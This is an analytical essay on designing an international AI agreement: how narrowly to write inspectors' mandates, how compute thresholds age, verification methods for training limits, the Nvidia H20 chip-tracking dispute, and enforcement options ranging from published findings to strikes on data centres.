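A narrow purpose stops an implementer from justifying any action that serves a vague goal. "Reducing the risks of AI" could cover almost anything, but inspectors can finish checking whether a company has trained a model with more than 10^24 operations. However, a narrow purpose can miss new dangers. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because controls on how people run finished models would be more invasive. They also note early signs that developers can get more out of a model by using more compute when it runs, which a limit on training would not catch.

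Negotiators can also write a closed list of permitted acts. Scher and colleagues propose one for developers, who could use only approved techniques in any training run above 10^22 operations. They leave the list of inspection methods open, so these "may include, but are not limited to" cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips. An inspectorate could stretch those words as NATO stretched "all necessary measures". But if the list were closed, a cheat would know where inspectors wouldn't look. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited.

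Named exclusions rule out the abuses that a party fears most. They can backfire, because an implementer may argue that the parties meant to allow anything they did not exclude. The Security Council excluded an occupation force from Libya, but special forces still went in. Scher and colleagues would bar parties from using the agreement's penalties as a pretext for regime change. This directly addresses the complaint about Libya, but whether a penalty is a pretext depends on motive, and governments rarely agree about motives. They can more easily tell whether an inspector has done something visible, such as copying a model.

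A sunset clause would have forced the coalition in Libya to ask for permission again. The drawback is that every renewal gives each party with a veto a chance to end the mandate. Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. A mandate with one-year terms needs nine renewals to last ten years, so it has about a 39% chance of doing so (0.9^9), while one with five-year terms needs only one renewal and has a 90% chance. Russia ended the mandate of the panel on North Korea sanctions this way in 2024, and Russia and China did the same to the panel on Iran sanctions in September 2026. The parties to an AI agreement could let the inspectors' powers expire while the limits on training stayed in force, so that a failed vote would not make a dangerous training run legal. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration, with a review conference every three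 years instead of a sunset clause.

Regular reporting is the least demanding of these tools, and Welsh recommends it for military missions, as in UN peacekeeping. It helps only if the reports cover the implementer, and those in the weakened Hormuz text would not have. Reports also leak, so an AI inspectorate would do better to record what its staff asked to see than what they saw.

If a body settles what the text means, governments don't each have to rule on their own case. But someone will accuse that body of abusing its power, as the WTO's judges found. Scher and colleagues would have an Executive Council make the final decision on disputes, with only the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, so neither country could lose a case there. A small panel that quickly published non-binding opinions would have less power, but it would make it more embarrassing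 for a government to interpret the text in bad faith.

The right to leave limits what a state can lose, the *c* in the simple rule for permitting a mandate, and so makes the state more willing to sign. It also lets a party leave just when the others need it to stay. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The departing state would also have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. They concede that this goes beyond the precedents they found. Their fear of a sudden race is reasonable, but making a country dismantle its AI industry as a condition of leaving would greatly weaken its right to leave.

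### A limit that goes out of date

Arms control treaties often contain numbers because a number leaves less to argue about. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a kiloton is still the same amount of energy today. A fixed cap on the number of operations used to train an AI model would allow more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so training a model of a given ability takes less compute every year.

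Scher and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year, based on a 2024 study of language models released up to 2023. That study's margin of error ran from roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The figure is old for this field, and the current rate could well be higher.

Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. If efficiency triples each year, a run at that limit two years later would do the work of 9 × 10^24 operations today. At the low and high ends of the range, the figure would be about 3 × 10^24 and 28 × 10^24. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals under which only a joint international laboratory could exceed 10^23 or 10^24 operations. The European Union's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25. The hundredfold gap between 10^23 and 10^25 equals about four years of progress at the threefold rate.

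The minimum size of the data centres that inspectors must watch shrinks in the same way. Scher and colleagues would monitor only clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To catch models of the same ability, inspectors would have to lower the threshold to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if possible.

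So someone has to be able to lower the thresholds, and every cut brings more people under the agreement. An inspectorate that began with a few hundred data centres could end up inspecting universities and small firms without any change in its stated purpose. Under this draft, the parties would assume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation, including people newly covered by a cut, was trying to build superintelligence, and the penalties go as far as military action.

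Scher and colleagues hope to slow the problem by banning research that would make training much more efficient. Parties to their agreement could not fund, teach or publish such research. This would keep the thresholds useful for longer, but it would extend the mandate from machines to research, and officials would have to decide which research to ban. A limit defined by risk, which one proposal in the 2025 review uses, would not go out of date. But whoever judged which risks were tolerable would have much more power than someone who only counted operations.

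### Who may change the number

The parties could write a formula into the agreement. If the limit started at 10^24 operations and fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. The parties would accept the later cuts when they signed, so none could complain that the terms had changed without its consent. But the formula would probably be wrong. If efficiency rose 5.3-fold a year, a run at the limit after three years would match a run of 5.5 × 10^24 operations at the start. If it rose only 1.8-fold a year, the same run would match one of about 2 × 10^23, and the agreement would ban harmless work. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

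A technical committee could respond to a jump like that within days, and could test new models to see what a given amount of training now produces. But its members would decide how much of a country's AI industry came under foreign inspection, and a government that disliked their decisions would soon accuse them of serving its rival. Many states thought the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had changed its terms by a majority vote in 2018, and that dispute disrupted its budget meetings for years.

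A unanimous consent rule protects every party from unwelcome changes to the text, but the agreement's effect can still change. As training improves, a fixed compute limit allows more powerful models. A government that wanted such models could get them by refusing to agree to a lower limit.

Scher and colleagues propose combining a committee with state consent. The Director-General, who heads their technical body, could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each block approval.

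This is a sensible compromise, but its wording could cause the kind of dispute it should prevent. The Director-General could announce the same change again on day 31, and it is unclear whether a government could veto the change during the first 30 days. For less urgent changes, one article has the technical body "propose" them, while under another it "may change" definitions subject to a veto. If Washington or Beijing stays silent, a change would fail under the first wording but stand under the second.

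A formula could set the normal path, and the committee could depart from it by no more than, say, a factor of three in a year. Larger changes would need consent or would expire after 30 days, and the Director-General could not repeat them. Governments would then know the limits on what officials could do to them without their consent.

Other countries would have less protection under this draft. The Executive Council can amend the main text by consensus among its members, so the United States and China could rewrite the agreement for everybody. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve, in writing, every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in any member country. Scher and colleagues want few governments involved so that the agreement can adapt quickly. India or France might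 reasonably question these terms, especially as they could leave only by giving up their chips.

### One inspection clause, read by a rival

Suppose the negotiators agree on this sentence:

> Inspectors shall have access to all sites, records and persons necessary to verify compliance with this Agreement.

The wording is defensible, but it doesn't say who decides what is "necessary", and a Chinese security official would assume that the inspectors do. If the agreement also restricts research, any university laboratory would count as a site, and an engineer's private messages would count as records. An American official would worry that Chinese inspectors could ask a cloud company for its customer list, which might include intelligence agencies. Both officials would have reason to worry, since the UN's inspectors in Iraq had almost unlimited access and American agencies exploited it.

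The Chemical Weapons Convention is tighter, allowing inspections at short notice "for the sole purpose" of resolving questions about possible non-compliance. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea and add limits, including a maximum of 20 such inspections a year in any country and a requirement that both the accuser and the accused approve the inspection team. But under their proposal, an inspection could begin on credible information about "dangerous AI activities", a term that the technical body can elaborate and modify, so the grounds for inspection could widen without any change to the article on inspections.

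A tighter clause might read:

> Inspectors may enter a declared data centre only to find out whether a training run there has exceeded the limit in force. For that purpose they may count the AI chips, read the electricity meters and read the sealed logs of chip use. Any other act requires the host's written consent. They may not copy models, training data, customer records or building plans. They shall report that a run exceeded the limit, that none did, or that they could not tell. Every party shall receive a list of what the inspectors asked to see. If the host believes that a request goes beyond these three acts, it may refuse for up to 72 hours while a panel of three decides. Nobody may alter the logs during that time. The inspectors' powers under this article end after five years unless the parties renew them.

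The narrower clause gives the suspicious official far fewer grounds for suspicion, but it also restricts an honest inspector. A developer could split a run of 1.6 × 10^24 operations between two data centres so that neither exceeded a limit of 10^24. Negotiators could prevent this by counting all the operations that went into the same model, wherever they took place. But inspectors at one site would then need records from others, perhaps in other countries, to check the total, and paragraph 2 would have to be broadened to allow this. The clause also doesn't cover undeclared data centres, which would need a separate article with a higher standard of evidence. Finally, because the clause refers to "the limit in force", a loose rule for changing the limit could widen what the clause allows.

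### When a careful text is not enough

The UN force in Bosnia shows the danger of narrow mandates. In April 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, a besieged town full of Bosnian Muslim refugees, a "safe area". In June it told peacekeepers to deter attacks on six such areas. The resolution's sponsors avoided the words "protect" and "defend", and the Council authorised the peacekeepers to use force while "acting in self-defence". UN planners thought that proper deterrence would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council approved only 7,600.

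When Bosnian Serb forces advanced on Srebrenica in July 1995, a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers were guarding the town. Air strikes required the agreement of both UN and NATO officials, and the peacekeepers received no help apart from a few bombs dropped on the last afternoon. The town fell on 11 July, and over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

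The wording of the mandate was probably not the main constraint in Bosnia, although a mandate written to reassure cautious governments can leave people to die. The same June 1993 resolution let states use "all necessary measures" from the air to support the peacekeepers, and NATO relied on it for a bombing campaign that began on 30 August 1995 and lasted about two weeks. In July the peacekeepers had lacked enough troops, political backing and a quick way to get permission for air support. By the end of August governments had become willing to act, and the UN had transferred its part of the decision on air strikes from a civilian official to a general.

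For an AI agreement, this suggests that limiting what inspectors may do is safer than requiring them to ask permission each time. Scher and colleagues get this partly wrong, since they require consensus in the Executive Council for every inspection of a suspected site. The United States or China could block an inspection of itself, and a training run could finish while the Council's members argued.

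Scher and colleagues would have another reason to object to tight clauses, because they believe a single hidden project anywhere could end in human extinction. If they are right, a loophole is far worse than years of intrusive inspection. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower will weigh the loophole against the inspections differently. But even a government that shared their fears would need its rival to sign, and a broad mandate makes that harder.

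Careful wording may not persuade the rival either. Russia and China vetoed the February 2012 draft on Syria even though it ruled out military action. According to Garwood-Gowers, they complained in July that the next draft did not explicitly rule it out. Limits can win over a state that would welcome the agreement if it did not fear a stretched mandate, but they do little to persuade one that expects to lose from the agreement even if everyone keeps to it.

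Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route, which they present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Next would come yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only later limits and inspections. Each step would let the two governments see each other keep a small promise before they risked a larger one. But the steps would take time. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years of preparation a training run at the originally planned limit could achieve what would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

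## Checking AI rules without giving rivals a means of spying

Even advance notice of a large training run is of little use unless the other government can check it, and a thorough check could reveal the technology the two sides are competing over. A developer could prove what it had trained by handing over its code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors could then repeat part of the run and compare the results. But they could also copy the weights, which would give them the model, and learn the developer's methods from the code.

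Less detailed information can also be sensitive. A list of jobs might show that an air force uses a data centre, and the data centre's address gives a military planner a target. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar risk. But those two governments could retaliate against an attack. A weaker state might prefer to keep its sites secret, as Iran has done with the location of a new enrichment plant.

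### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, divide the task of checking compliance into four claims. Inspectors must establish that the chips did the work their owner declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that nobody is running a large data centre in secret. A cheat will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch a lie about any of the first three claims 90% of the time, but a lie about the fourth only 30% of the time, a careful cheat faces a 30% risk of being caught.

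Their methods cover only large-scale computing, defined as what thousands of advanced chips can do over several months. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity, 2,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in two months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24. Enforcing that limit would require more precise checks than these methods are meant to provide, and such checks usually reveal more about legitimate work too.

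### Six ways of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. In principle, each could test all four claims without the others.

| Layer | What it records | What the other side could learn | Possible misuse | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models each chip used | Only a pass or fail if the chip is secure, and almost everything if it isn't | Secret access for the chip's designer, or remote shutdown | Some features exist, but probably can't withstand a state |
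| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Code, data and parts of models, unless the analysis stays sealed | Copying secrets, or sabotage through the tap | Needs new methods of analysis, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | How busy a site is, and when | Bugs in the sensors, or clues to military activity | Needs new equipment and methods |
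| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Whatever an employee reveals | Recruiting spies | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | What employees know, and who knows it | Questions that go beyond the rules | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports and hacked files | Anything an agency can steal | Hard to tell from ordinary spying | Already in use |

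Two chip features could help verify how chips are used. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which can then sign a record of each job with a secret key stored on the chip. Confidential Computing lets two parties supply encrypted data that only a program they have both approved can read. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But these partners were cooperating, and a hostile government would try much harder to break the protection. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

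A chip could also be designed to slow down unless inspectors kept renewing its licence. This would turn a check into a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Network taps avoid relying on the chip's designer, but they collect too much data to store in full. A tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Nobody has fully solved the problem of working out from such samples which program had been running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording data at the link between the data centre and the outside world instead. This wouldn't require a processor that both sides trust, but it would provide only raw evidence, and inspectors would still need other methods to establish what the chips had computed.

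Sensors reveal less than taps but are easier to fool. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state might slow training by 20% to disguise it as ordinary use of a model. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine sensors with re-running random parts of the declared work on computers that the inspectors trust. If the results match and the power readings leave no unexplained activity, the state could have done little secret work. But a cheating state might fabricate records that pass the test, and it is unclear which further tests would prevent this.

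Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, are the most ready because they need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and it is hard to keep a secret among that many people. But fewer people will know about a violation as AI takes over more of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that once AI models are good enough at AI research, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts. It describes secret data centres as the hardest problem for inspectors. Whistleblowers and interviews may therefore be most useful in an agreement's early years.

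Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, because authorising international inspectors to spy would expose states to a new risk. This would help keep the inspectors out of spying, although they would still depend on governments for tips, as UNSCOM did.

### Using people where the technology isn't ready

Scher and Thiergart, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that most of the technical methods need years of research. They argue that governments could often make up for this by granting more physical access. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and watch what goes in and out of the building. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that inspectors could be ready to count chips within a year, but that secure ways for chips to report their location would take two to four years.

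Physical inspection was still clearly ahead of other methods in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated it "currently deployable". The paper also cited a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers whose designers did not think the strictest level was feasible yet. That level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

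Replacing devices with people makes accusations of overreach more likely, because a person notices things that a device would not record. An inspector who comes to read a power meter also sees the cooling system, the names on the equipment and the guards at the door. The host can take a meter apart to find out what it does, but it can't check what an inspector remembers or know who will question the inspector back home. Inspectors also bring equipment, which can hide spying devices, as it reportedly did in Iraq.

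Inspectors may also need more access over time. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could briefly look at a developer's code while measuring the power its chips draw. Once they knew the normal pattern for that model, they could monitor the power alone. But companies update their models often, and each new model would require another look at the code. Even if every request were honest, a single exception could become a routine right to read the developer's most sensitive material.

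Inspectors have one advantage over hidden electronics because the host can see them. It can escort them, object to their questions and expel them, but it might never discover a back door in a chip. Physical access may therefore cause less serious leaks, though more complaints.

Better technology might not end the complaints. Scher and Thiergart favour secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and monitor or restrict what they do. An international authority could update the processors remotely and give them new functions. This would keep them useful as AI changed, but a government that accepted them would also be agreeing to future updates it had not seen, which would amount to a broad mandate. The parties could narrow it by programming the processors to accept only updates signed by both the host and the authority.

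### Keeping secrets in the building

The host fears that a monitoring device does more than the inspectors claim, and the inspectors fear that the host has tampered with it so that it detects less. To reassure both, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, watch the factory that makes the devices, and take apart a random sample of them.

Sampling works best when many devices are bugged. If 100 of 1,000 devices were bugged, opening 30 at random would expose at least one about 96% of the time. If only five were, the chance would fall to about 14%, and a spy might need only one bugged device. The host would therefore also have to keep the devices off the internet and control what information leaves them.

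The strictest control is to let a device answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit, whereas a model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each contains 8 × 10^12 bits. An inspector who received one answer a day for ten years would have about 3,650 bits, far too few to reconstruct the model. But a single bit can reveal something valuable, such as whether a model can plan submarine patrols. The host therefore has to limit the questions as well as the answers, which is awkward because a developer that sees the questions in advance can prepare for them.

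Both sides have to trust the computer that produces the answers. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that the inspectors would supply and operate inside a room guarded by the host. The inspectors could rely on the computers because they had brought them. The host could block radio signals, watch the screens and check that nobody left with a storage device. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks still to be done.

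An agreement could also confine inspectors to certain parts of a site and require escorts at all times, as in nuclear arms control. The two sides could pick sites at random. With 200 declared data centres, for example, each side would write down a number in secret. They would then reveal the numbers together, add them, divide by 200 and use the remainder to pick the site. Neither side could control the result, so the host couldn't prepare a particular site and the inspectors couldn't choose one out of curiosity. Inspectors would still need another procedure for following up a tip, and those visits would remain the most likely to cause a quarrel.

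Whom the inspectors work for also matters. Baker and colleagues expect a state to trust a third party more than a rival, but say a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. That seems a weaker safeguard than UNMOVIC's rule that staff take no instructions from any government, because the interviewers would still report to the rival.

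AI systems could eventually do some of the inspecting. Unlike a person, an AI inspector could have its memory erased after a visit. The two governments would first have to agree on which model to use, and each would probably distrust one the other had built.

### Checking one data centre

Suppose a declared data centre has 5,000 of the chips described above, and the agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A run of that size would take roughly 694,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), so the data centre could complete it in about six days.

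Drawing on both sets of proposals, a check could work like this:

1. The operator declares the number of chips and keeps a sealed log of how many chip-hours each job uses.
2. Inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Cameras watch the racks and doors so that nobody can add or swap chips unseen.
3. The operator divides most of the chips into groups of 128 and connects the groups only by slow links, which the inspectors examine.
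4. For jobs that need faster links, the operator loads the code, data and intermediate results into a trusted cluster. The cluster re-runs randomly chosen segments and reports only whether they match the log.
5. Inspectors add up the chip-hours they have accounted for. They report that a run exceeded the limit, that none did, or that they could not tell.

Slow links work because chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per update, each exchange involves 200 gigabytes. That would take about 56 hours over a link limited to one megabyte a second, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. A chatbot's written answers would easily fit through the same link. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need a method soon, because inspectors never have to see any code.

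The links might be too slow for work with images or video, and new training methods might weaken the limit by needing less communication. A single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 operations on its own in about 226 days. The limit would make a prohibited run at this site take about 39 times longer, whereas Scher and Thiergart want violations to take more than 100 times longer.

The site has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors who accounted for 81% of them would have ruled out a prohibited run within that month. But a cheat could spread the run over a year, and inspectors would then have to account for more than 98% of the year's chip-hours. If the limit were 10^25, about 84% would be enough. A lower limit on training therefore requires more intrusive inspections, even at a data centre that has always obeyed it.

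Repeated random checks help catch a cheat who spreads a hidden run over a long period. A run hidden within one month would make about 19% of that month's log false, and re-running 20 random segments of equal length would expose it about 99% of the time. If the same run were spread over a year, only 1.6% of the log would be false, and 20 checks would expose it about 27% of the time. Twenty checks every month would raise the chance of exposure to about 98% by the end of the year. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record, which researchers have yet to show.

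| Information | Operator and its government | Inspectors | Rival government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and number of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agreement shares declarations |
| Serial numbers | All | A random sample | None |
| Camera pictures | Yes | Racks and doors only | No |
| Log of jobs | In full | Chip-hours, without customers' names | No |
| Code, training data and weights | Yes | No | No |
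| Results of re-runs | Match or no match | Match or no match | No |
| List of what inspectors asked to see | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the United States and China inspected each other directly, the last two columns would be identical, because the rival government would have everything the inspectors saw. A separate agency prevents this only if its staff do not report to their home governments. Even a perfect inspection of this data centre would not show whether the operator had another, undeclared one.

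### The quarrel over Nvidia's H20 chip

The United States and China have already disputed checks built into chips, even though no agreement between them called for such checks. In May 2025 two members of the US Congress, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips sold abroad to have "security mechanisms" for detecting smuggling. Its supporters hoped to stop chips from reaching China in breach of American export controls.

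On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with those controls. Washington had allowed sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" (a back door is a hidden way into a device). *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (China Daily, 2025) reports that the regulator also asked for supporting documents.

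The regulator based its public case on what Americans had said. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* refers to the lawmakers' call for tracking and to unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It does not describe any back door that Chinese engineers had found.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued against adding any, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia did defend optional software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent.

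No public evidence shows that the H20 had a back door, and China had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the chip because it wants its own chipmakers to grow. But the suspicion was not absurd while American lawmakers were openly asking for tracking, and Nvidia could not dispel it with a denial. To rule out hidden circuits, engineers would have to strip sample chips layer by layer and compare them with the design, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. They would also have to check the design itself, so Nvidia would have to disclose much of it to a country where its competitors are based.

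The dispute also shows why the two governments would struggle to rely on chips that monitor their own use. Beijing would worry that American chips revealed more than they should, and Washington would worry that Chinese chips failed to report violations. Separate monitoring devices that both sides had examined would avoid part of this problem.

### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that tracks the location of its data centre chips, and again denied that the chips contained a kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*). The company made the service, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (Converge Digest, 2026) described it as a free way to monitor the health and integrity of large numbers of chips.

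The chip industry was still resisting a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relayed an interview in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

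On 30 November Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia said the requirement would help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

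EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the software judges location partly from communication delays. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's answer within ten milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a quick reply proves the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove it is far away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and lets another device answer for it. Nvidia has shown that it can track chips on a large scale, but a government has far more means of extracting a key than a smuggler or a cloud company does.

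Less than a year after launching the software as an optional tool, Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers, and the software's records help an American agency enforce its rules. Nvidia announced the change openly and did not break a promise by making it, and tracking a chip's location is different from being able to switch it off. Still, a Chinese official who had feared that monitoring tools would acquire new purposes could reasonably cite this as an example.

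Congress may go further. In November it was considering adding the Chip Security Act or similar bills to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits as one of several ways to comply. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before an audit it expected, and argues for random or very short-notice visits. Such visits should help catch smugglers, but they are harder for a suspicious host to accept.

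*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for checks under an international AI agreement. It rates remote tours, in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera, as relatively invasive, and video inspections as invasive only during setup. Such trials could show whether the equipment works and how much it costs, but not whether rivals would accept it from each other, because one government writes the export rules and everyone else submits to them. If an international inspectorate later relied on Nvidia's tracking records, it would be using data collected by an American company for American enforcement, and China would have good reason to ask for a different source.

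## Which enforcement powers rivals might accept for AI

Suppose inspectors, using equipment that both governments trust, find that a Chinese or American developer has exceeded a training limit. The agreement would need a penalty for this. Before signing, each government would ask how the other could use that penalty against it even if it followed the rules.

### From a published finding to an air strike

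| Penalty | Who could start it | Who could stop it | Can it be undone? | Possible wider aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the finding | Inspectors | The agreement's council, if it must approve publication | Inspectors can correct an error, but can't take back a secret | Discrediting a competitor |
| Loss of shared benefits | The council, or the states that supply them | The same bodies | Mostly | Keeping other countries dependent |
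| Suspension of chip supply | The few governments that control the supply chain, above all the United States | The same governments | Sales can resume, but the lost time is gone | Holding back a rival's economy |
| Sanctions | Any government on its own account, or the UN Security Council | Whoever imposed them, or a veto in the Council | Mostly | Weakening or toppling a government |
| Sabotage | Any state with the skill | The attacker, or the target's defences | Copied data can be restored, but wrecked chips can't | Spying, or preparing for war |
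| Strikes on data centres | Any state with the weapons | The attacker, or the target's defences | No | Disarming a rival or toppling its government |

The mildest penalty can lead to harsher ones. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks. Losing shared benefits may also be a harsher penalty than it sounds. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues count monitored access to AI chips among the benefits of membership, so a country that makes no chips could lose its supply.

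Cutting off chips would also hurt China far more than the United States, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, but that would be a trade war rather than a penalty under the agreement.

### A treaty that lets one state attack

Under Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a single member state may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking the rules to build superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the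 UN Security Council.

The attacker must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This improves on the Libya mandate, which never required the intervening states to define an end point. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements.

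The draft lets a state attack without prior approval, and the public statement need not include any evidence. The state that wants to attack therefore declares the breach itself, as the United States and Britain did over Iraq in 2003. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards and can call for sanctions if it finds the attack unnecessary or disproportionate. But the United States and China hold the Council's first seats, and either could block a finding against itself. The draft leaves unclear whether the Council must also certify that the threat is over. If it must, an attacker with a seat could block this and keep bombing.

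Formally, the article applies equally to everyone, but it would mostly threaten weaker states, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and would hesitate to bomb each other's data centres. A state outside the agreement would not have promised to forgo retaliation. Members also couldn't authorise each other to break the UN Charter, which overrides other treaties and recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and his co-authors argue that self-defence may require acting before an attack, but many governments reject that reading when no attack is imminent.

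Scher and colleagues cite precedents that would not reassure Beijing: Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges; the strikes on Iran in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. China condemned both bombing campaigns, and the one in 1998 followed inspections that American spies had exploited.

They defend the article by saying that governments would attack a superintelligence project anyway, and that writing the power down makes the threat clearer and allows limits on its use. This is fair, since a state acting without a treaty would face none of those limits. But the article gives an attacker a respectable legal argument it would otherwise lack. Russia objected to the Hormuz draft for that reason, even after the sponsors had removed the authorisation.

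### Deterrence without a mandate

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that can begin without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to disable its project before it succeeded.

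A rival might escalate from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. If those failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks's example of a red line, an act that would provoke an attack, is running thousands of AIs that do AI research without human help. They might improve their successors fast enough to leave every other country behind.

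If there is no common mandate, no state can be accused of exceeding one. Russia could not have complained of a broken promise over Libya if nobody had asked for its permission. But there would also be no written rules on what an attacker may hit or when it must stop, so each state would judge for itself whether another had gone too far.

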